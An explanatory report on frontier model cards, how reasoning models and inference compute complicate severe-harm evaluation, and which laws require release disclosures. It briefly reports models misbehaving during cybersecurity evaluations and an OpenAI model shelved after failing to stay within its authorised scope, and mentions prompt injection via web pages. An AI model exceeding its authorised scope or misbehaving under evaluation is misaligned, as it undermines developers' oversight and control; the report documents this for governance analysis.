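# Safety evaluation at the release of advanced reasoning models: what the model card should report when capabilities jump

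## Model cards, reasoning models and capability jumps

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing its intended uses, test results, known limits and safety findings. For the most capable language models, the card also includes a judgment about whether someone could use the model to cause severe harm, by making a weapon or mounting a large cyberattack, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. They have made that judgment harder because their ability depends on how much computation they use for each answer and can rise substantially between releases.

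### From two pages to three hundred

Model cards were first proposed to address bias in software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one or two pages should accompany every released machine-learning model. Researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems into use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down their results by group before putting a model into use, as American regulators have required of clinical trials since 1998.

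The template in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper includes completed cards for two small models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments. No heading deals with deliberate large-scale misuse, and such a heading would have had little relevance to a smile detector.

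The practice spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 cards and reports that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Meanwhile, the cards for the most capable models grew much longer. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 recent cards with their supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all, and finds that the longer kind averaged some 30,700 words. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts Anthropic's card for those two models at 319 pages.

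Much of the added length covers topics other than weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on health advice, hallucination, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends) and the monitoring of the model's reasoning before the assessment of severe-harm capabilities begins on page 71. Some cards remain short because they rely on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for the model GPT-5.2, refers to the two preceding cards for most of its safety approach.

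Developers also revise cards after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after release. Among other changes, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) now has a change log at the top of its contents. Anyone who cites a card should therefore note the version's date.

### Four documents that are easy to confuse

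"Model card" and "system card" are nearly synonymous in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a system card as a description of an AI system's properties and risk profile, and notes that companies use either label for their release reports. Strictly, a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, while a system also includes the safeguards, tools and product around them.

When one model is released as two products, the model card has to make clear whether a test measures the model or a product. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Testing what the weights can do gives one result for both, but testing what users can get out of each product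 gives two. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* covers both levels for a coding model. It describes training against harmful tasks, which applies to the model, as well as the sandbox where it runs code and the limits on its network access, which apply to the product.

A safety-framework report has a narrower scope than a model card. It gives one model's results against the developer's safety framework, the standing policy that specifies which abilities require which safeguards. Some developers include these results in the model card. Google DeepMind publishes a separate report. Its eight-page *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the framework results in a single table and refers to that report for the details.

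A periodic risk report covers the developer's overall situation at a given date, across several models. Anthropic publishes these reports and relies on them in its model cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports the company's overall judgment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", as set out in an August risk report. A reader who wants to check the reasoning also needs the August report.

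*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares two ways for a company to report on models it uses in-house. Adding a section to the system card is convenient, but it may leave out internal uses that aren't tied to a particular release, such as continuing AI research. A standalone periodic report would cover those uses but require a new reporting routine. It could also miss a model released between two editions, so neither document replaces the other.

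### Reasoning models and inference compute

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the text so far. A conventional model goes more or less straight to its answer, so it uses little more computation on a hard question than on an easy one of the same length. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often called a chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, check a step, and start over. This working becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next, so it can build on earlier steps.

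Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to good scores more likely. For example, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

After training ends, a user or developer can have a model do more work on a problem without changing its weights. They can allow a longer chain of thought, run many attempts and keep the best, or place the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated tries. Each method uses more inference compute, the computation spent while a model answers. Sometimes this is a product setting. Google DeepMind, for example, offers Gemini 3 Pro with an optional Deep Think mode, meant to improve its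 performance on complex problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can move a result. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that someone can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

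1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 10 per cent, the same weights produce at least one success 10 per cent of the time with one attempt, about 65 per cent with ten, and about 99.5 per cent with fifty.

The conclusion depends heavily on these assumptions. Software that either runs or crashes nearly satisfies them, but a laboratory protocol is much further from doing so, because a wrong protocol may look right until somebody tries it. Real attempts also tend to share the same mistakes, and where *p* is zero, repetition does not help.

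A score is incomplete without its compute setting. Campsie and colleagues point out that differences in reasoning effort and scaffolding can make two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. For safety, the main worry is that a test run with little compute may miss what a patient user with more compute could extract. Google DeepMind repeated its severe-harm tests of Gemini 3 Pro in Deep Think mode and reported results "consistent with" those of the standard mode. The card gives no separate figures, so a reader cannot tell how much the extra computation changed the results.

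### How a safety framework reaches a decision

Safety frameworks differ in vocabulary but share a chain of reasoning, and an invented case is the easiest way into it.

Suppose a developer worries about a threat scenario in which burglars use its model to open the electronic locks on apartment buildings. Burglars who know electronics can already do this, so the developer reasons that the danger lies in a model that could guide someone with no training from start to finish, and it uses that level of ability as the capability threshold.

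Direct testing would be slow because it would mean recruiting novices and buying locks. The developer therefore writes ten automated exercises in lock analysis and sets an alert threshold at six correct, somewhat below the score at which it would expect a novice to succeed. The previous model solved three, and the new one solves seven.

The alert shows that the threshold may be near, so the developer now runs the slow trial. Eight of twenty novices open a lock with the model's help, compared with one of twenty without it. The developer concludes that the model has reached the capability threshold and adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for this kind of help, monitors conversations for them and closes the accounts of people who persist. It also protects the weights from theft, because a thief could remove the other safeguards. Finally, it tests whether people can get around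 the safeguards and decides, based on the remaining risk, whether to make a general release, a limited one or none.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this pattern. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each critical threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It sets alert thresholds slightly lower, in case a model reaches the critical threshold before the next assessment. Once a model reaches a critical threshold, Google also requires a safety case, an argument others can assess, to show that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

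An alert does not always lead to a finding that the model is dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a cybersecurity benchmark but solved none of the 13 in the second version end to end. Google DeepMind recorded that the model met the alert threshold but did not reach the capability threshold.

A simple rule can link a model card's findings to decisions about the model. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) rates four kinds of risk from low to critical. The company could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

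Below a capability threshold, a developer can justify release by arguing that the model cannot perform the dangerous task, so safeguards matter less. Above the threshold, the case for release depends entirely on the safeguards. The first argument fails if the tests understated the model's ability, and the second fails if someone gets past the safeguards. A jump in capability can force a developer to switch from the first argument to the second in a single release.

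The thresholds are imprecise because developers usually define them in words, and a test score does not automatically show whether a model has reached one. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed the decision. The objection is fair, because testing against a threshold is uninformative if no result could trigger it.

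### Two senses of "capability jump"

People use "jump" for two kinds of event. The first is a rise in measured ability that is larger than one would expect from the trend in recent releases. Anthropic described something like this in April 2026, when it wrote of a "striking leap" in the benchmark scores of Claude Mythos Preview. The second is a change that undermines the developer's reasons for judging the previous model safe. Google calls this a "material capability increase" and gives the example of a new version that reaches a critical threshold the old version had not reached.

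The burglary case shows that a jump in general ability and the failure of a safety argument can each occur without the other. Suppose a general index of ability has been rising by four points per release. One new model gains twelve points, all from mathematics and translation, and still solves three lock exercises out of ten. It is above the trend, but the safety argument about locks still holds. Another gains the usual four points, but they include the skill that novices lacked, so untrained people can now open doors and the old safety argument no longer holds. Steady growth will eventually cross a fixed threshold, even if it never speeds up.

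In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November 2026 model card, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. But he finds too few data points on OpenAI's own capability index to tell whether the model is on trend or above it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is close to the opposite case. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now finds that "a change of slope" fits its capability index better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier. A steeper slope means that capabilities continue to grow faster, which brings every later threshold closer. Anthropic maintained that its argument about misalignment risk still held, though the new capabilities had weakened some of the supporting claims. On AI research, however, Mowshowitz argues that the evidence could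 not rule out the twofold acceleration that Anthropic treats as a threshold. The day after release, Anthropic declared that threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

A safety argument can also weaken when capability has hardly changed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model's effect on the pace of the company's AI research was in line with current trends. It still raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. New evidence about behaviour prompted the change, so recording it as a capability jump in either sense would be a mistake.

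### Research synthesis

Research synthesis is the ability to find, reconcile and combine results from many sources into a conclusion that none of them states alone. Ordinary tests of knowledge can easily miss it. Suppose one paper reports that a coating breaks down above 60°C, and a maintenance manual gives a pump's running temperature as 70°C. Only someone who has both can conclude that the coating will fail in that pump. If another paper puts the limit at 80°C, the reader has to work out why the papers disagree, and may find that the coating was tested dry in the second one.

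OpenAI's deep research product carries out multi-step research on the internet. It runs on an early version of the o3 reasoning model, adapted for web browsing. It searches, interprets text, images and PDFs, changes direction in response to what it finds, and can write and run code to analyse data. Before launch, OpenAI did extra safety work on private information about people and on malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Both risks come from browsing and would exist even if the product were poor at combining what it read.

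Collecting sources is also a different skill from judging them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's card on an exercise with expert teams, in which the company found Mythos 5.2 highly capable of supporting literature review. But the model cited work of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A test of single facts would detect neither the strength nor the weakness.

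## What must be published at release, and by when

Model cards began as a voluntary practice, but since August 2025 laws have begun to require similar reports. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) matter most to a company releasing an advanced reasoning model. The three American laws share most of their wording. Under the EU law, the main report goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

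| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | As in California, for models available in New York | As in California |
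| **What the developer must state** | Basic facts and intended uses; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role | The model's behaviour, risk assessment and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | As in California | As in California, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| **Who reads it** | The public | The EU's AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary | The public | The public; auditors check compliance from 2028 |
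| **Deadline** | Before or at deployment | By market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
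| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards this threshold, including the training that turns a conventional model into a reasoning model, but inference does not. According to the law firm ZwillGen, some provisions apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

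Every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can meet these legal requirements by publishing a model card that contains all this information.

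The law sets a low minimum for disclosure. It requires summaries but prescribes no particular test, so a developer could comply with a card that gives no scores, sample sizes or compute settings. The developer may also redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

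The main constraint on the quality of the summaries is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an overconfident model card is probably lawful if the developer had decent grounds for its confidence.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

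The California Legislature's definition excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. The exclusion covers a hazardous fact that a model repeats from a textbook. On a plain reading, it does not cover a conclusion that a model reaches by combining ten public papers, none of which states it, because that conclusion is not available anywhere in similar form. A developer who dismisses such a result because "it's all on the internet" is using a broader exclusion than the law provides. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the same reasoning applies there.

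### "Substantially modified"

None of the three state laws defines "substantially modified", although whether an upgrade needs a new report depends on that phrase. California leaves the test to developers. Each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to require disclosure. New York and Illinois do the same. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they need not write a framework, so they don't have to publish a test.

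This arrangement is defensible because a fixed legal test might be out of date within a year, and developers know best what changed. The drawback is that the company with the duty to publish also chooses what triggers that duty.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is the company's framework under SB 53. It gives detailed conditions for updating the reports OpenAI owes in Europe, such as a material change in capability through further training. It also provides for lighter tests when OpenAI releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has changed. But it has no separate criterion for what counts as "substantially modified" under the Californian law, so an outsider can't use it to work out whether a particular upgrade requires a new transparency report.

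Reasoning models make the gap harder to handle, because a higher compute limit or a better scaffold can add ability without changing the weights. It is unclear whether this produces "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and it will remain so until a regulator or a court takes a position. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think has already prompted one dispute over whether an upgrade needed its own assessment.

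### The European Model Report

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce the risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out procedures for meeting those duties. Signing the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance by other means. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

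A provider that signs the Code prepares a Model Report for each covered model. According to the law firm BCLP, the provider sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before the model goes on the market, and the report describes how the provider identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. It also explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. The provider must still submit an interim report without delay, explaining why it is going ahead and how the release changes the wider risk picture. It therefore needs its argument for release by launch day, even if the full write-up of the evidence comes later.

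Lighter duties apply to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. For each risk, the provider compares the new model with that reference model. It must foresee no materially different way for harm to come about, find that the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and know of no change in design, ability or safeguards that would increase the risk. If the model passes, the provider can skip independent outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its Model Report.

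A model with a real capability jump ought to fail the benchmark condition if the benchmarks cover the ability that improved. If the model has become much better at combining findings but the light-weight benchmarks test only single facts, its scores may hardly change, and the provider could place it in the lighter category in good faith. Anyone relying on the exemption should therefore check whether the benchmarks cover that ability.

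OpenAI also commits to updating its Model Report after launch if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". This condition almost exactly matches the second sense of "capability jump", a change that defeats the old safety argument. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It will not consider one necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

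### New York and Illinois

New York began with a tougher law than California's, then amended it to be more similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

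The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a report with the same contents and deadline as California's, and a model card again satisfies the duty. New York differs in its regulator, an office it is creating within its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine stress that the department may make rules "as needed", a power California's agency lacks. New York could use this power to define "substantially modified". Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department, giving their owners and contact points, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

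Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the only state to require an independent audit. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the law, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor can see the unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

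It is unclear when Illinois will first require model cards. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date and 1 January 2028 as the start of both transparency reporting and audits. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the 2028 date to the safety framework and the audit, and gives no separate date for the transparency report. On the text alone, the basic report could be due for any release from 1 January 2027.

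McDermott's reading fits the risk summaries better, because they describe assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. A developer that already publishes a model card for California loses little by treating the earlier date as binding.

### Penalties and enforcement

The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under the state's law, and only against a large developer. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and can now request information, demand access to a model or order its recall.

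SB 53 also makes a developer's own framework enforceable, and an early dispute in California concerned compliance with one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute shows a weakness in making companies liable under rules they write themselves, because vague rules are easier to comply with.

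Federal action could also overturn the state laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The voluntary pledges, 2023 to 2026

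Before these laws, developers had made public promises, and critics still judge late cards against them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to publish reports on significant new public releases of models more powerful than those then available. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations and effects on society, but the companies set no deadline. In a progress report for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI (2023) described how it was carrying out these commitments and developing its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

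In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they applied them. The text allows exceptions where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. It does not specify a card for each model or a deadline for publishing one. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described a scorecard that rates each risk before and after safeguards, so that the company can confirm the risk is acceptable "prior to any model release". That commits OpenAI to finishing its assessment before release, but not to publishing it by then.

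More recently OpenAI promised to develop voluntary frontier standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support". Those standards would need to add a deadline, which the earlier pledges clearly lacked. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made it industry practice to publish frameworks, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

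### Three late cards

OpenAI launched its deep research product on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. It published the model card 23 days later, on 25 February, when it extended the product to its cheaper plans. OpenAI says in the card that it tested the product for safety before the first launch. If so, only publication was delayed, which is more forgivable than delayed testing. But for three weeks, paying customers used a new research agent while outsiders could not examine the tests or catch errors in them.

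The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was more intense. Google released the model as "experimental" on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card in mid-April. Before the card came out, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing and adversarial testing.

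In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available in June, so the card was about two months early by Google's definition of release. It was three weeks late by the lawmakers' definition. The Seoul text does not settle which definition is right, so an outright breach is hard to prove. But the lawmakers' definition better fits the purpose of a card, which is to let people judge a model's risks while others are using it. A person who misuses a model gains as much from an experimental version as from a finished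 one.

The third case is less clear-cut. On 30 September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new frontier model as "rolling out soon", and at first only a limited group of testers had access. Google's fuller account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), came 13 days later. SB 53 was in force by then, so the timing raises a legal question that the two earlier cases did not. The report was due on the testers' first day of access if they were customers doing ordinary work with the model, but not until the wider rollout if they had it mainly to evaluate it.

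### When does release begin?

The state laws are more precise about this than the pledges. The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition exempts access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, and the Illinois General Assembly added research to the exempt purposes. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model is experimental, how many people have access or whether they pay, so the labels "preview" and "beta" make no difference, and both 2025 launches would have counted as deployment.

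Claude Mythos Preview shows how the test applies to limited access. In April 2026 Anthropic published a full model card for it while offering the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Under the Californian definition this looks more like an ordinary deployment than a card without a release, which is how commentators tend to treat it, because a partner that searches its own software for flaws is using the model, not primarily evaluating it. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish a report anyway, although the report could have been far shorter.

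A company could give a model to fifty business customers, ask each for feedback and call this evaluation. The word "primary" is supposed to prevent that, but applying it requires knowing the purpose of the access, which outsiders rarely do. A model card would help by stating who had access before publication, from what date and for what purpose.

Internal use falls outside the definition, so a developer can run a model for months on its own research and coding without publishing anything about it. Large developers in California must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. New York's version is stricter in one respect, because developers need the state's agreement to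 use a different schedule.

This leaves a gap, because a developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never gives to a third party for use. Results bad enough to stop a release can therefore stay private, while a model that passes gets a long public card. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, describes how OpenAI made the cautious choice to drop its plan for a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. If the company goes on using the model internally, regulators may learn something from the confidential summaries, but other developers who might be about to train a model with the same fault would not.

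Under the state laws, a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A single review on launch day would come too late for the decision about internal use. Staged reviews, such as OpenAI's in November 2026, fit the requirement better, provided that each stage has evidence about the model as it was at that point. Training may continue between the first internal use and general availability, so the published card should state which version the developer tested at each stage.

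## Deciding whether an upgrade needs its own assessment

Developers change their products more often than they train a new model from scratch. They add a mode that reasons for longer, raise a compute limit, train a version for biologists or connect an existing model to a search engine. Before each release, the developer has to decide whether its last severe-harm assessment still applies. A full assessment requires scarce experts and can delay the release, so developers first run a smaller check to see whether they need one.

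### Google's two conditions

Under the April 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google does a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. Later versions of the same model get a full assessment only if they have changed enough. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so even a big upgrade can count as a later version and not automatically get a full assessment.

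Google first puts a later version through a "material capability change assessment", typically after a round of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training. Google considers where the version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It compares the version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several releases old. This baseline stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. If five updates in a row each gain three points, each gain looks small, but the fifth version is fifteen points above the last one Google fully assessed.

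Google then requires a full reassessment if two conditions both hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

To judge the second condition, Google may run lightweight versions of its severe-harm tests and confirm that the upgraded model is still below the capability thresholds. In the burglary example, the model that improved only at mathematics and translation would meet the first condition but not the second.

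Requiring both conditions saves experts' time for changes that bear on a particular danger. But Google gives no figure for "material" and says only that it "may" run the light-weight tests, so it can clear an upgrade using only general benchmarks and its own judgment. Google may also have no post-training run to prompt the check when it upgrades a reasoning model with a longer thinking limit or a better scaffold, since neither needs new training.

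Google's framework deals with this problem indirectly. In a full assessment, Google tries to match the scaffolding and inference compute of the systems people will probably build with the model. If it did that well for the original model, the assessment already covers a later mode that runs the same weights for longer. But if the new mode uses far more compute than the testers did, the old result is weak evidence about it.

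### OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts less weight on the size of the change. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. So a model that already has safeguards for the "High" biological threshold can get better at biology without triggering the framework, as long as it has no plausible chance of reaching the next threshold, "Critical".

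OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- frontier models that it plans to release externally
- agents that substantially extend the capability frontier, including important ones that only its staff use
- significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, letting users fine-tune it or adding major features, if they make the earlier reports inapplicable
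- incremental updates, or smaller models distilled from larger ones, with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability

If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that was below the High threshold, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

The example about deployment changes fits products that combine existing parts. In OpenAI's deep research product, the model could not have found new papers without a browser, and a search engine alone could not have reconciled them. Testing the model and the search tool separately would have missed the product's ability to synthesize research. In its framework for Californian and European law, OpenAI also lists integrations that materially increase risk as a possible reason to update a model's safety report. Google's first condition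 fits such products less well because it concerns a model version's capabilities, and the weights may not have changed.

Every model that the Preparedness Framework covers goes through automated tests. The advisory group can then ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. Since the automated tests are compulsory, the most important decision is whether the framework covers the upgrade.

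Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared a critical cybersecurity threshold. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. These reviews apply when a model is about to reach more people. An upgrade to a product already on public sale does not enter a new stage, so OpenAI still needs a way to judge how much the product has changed.

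In its recent model cards, Anthropic considers whether new evidence of any kind changes its overall argument about risk, as the testing incidents did for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Those incidents would not have required a new assessment under Google's rule for upgrades, which is triggered by a rise in capability.

### The precedent of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, subscribers could switch the function on in the Gemini app for a limited number of requests a day. The function gave the model extra inference time to generate, evaluate and combine several ideas in parallel.

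Users saw Deep Think only as a switch, but Google gave it its own model card. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it ran full evaluations because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. Scores rose from 21.6 to 34.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and from 31.6 to 60.7 per cent on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google had also trained the model with new reinforcement-learning techniques, so extra compute was only part of the change.

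When Google DeepMind assessed Deep Think, it found that the model had enough technical knowledge in some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach the company's alert threshold. The company could not yet tell whether the model had also reached the capability threshold, so it released Deep Think with additional safeguards. It could have missed the warning if it had treated Deep Think as Gemini 2.5 Pro with more time to think.

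### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Google handled the next big upgrade differently. On 12 February 2026 it announced "a major upgrade" to its *Gemini 3 Deep Think* mode. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and 48.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. It also reached gold-medal level on the written parts of the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads.

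The announcement contained no safety results. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the upgrade that day, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could get access through Google's API. A consumer subscription gives access to many more people than a few trusted testers, so the release would not fit the exception in Google's current framework.

Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. He argued that the incentives are bad if companies that do nothing get "a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Google corrected its first statement and then said its framework did not require an assessment for the added capability. Google also said it had run extra safety tests and would share them soon.

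On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the upgraded Deep Think turned out to be a way of running this new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model did not reach any of the capability thresholds.

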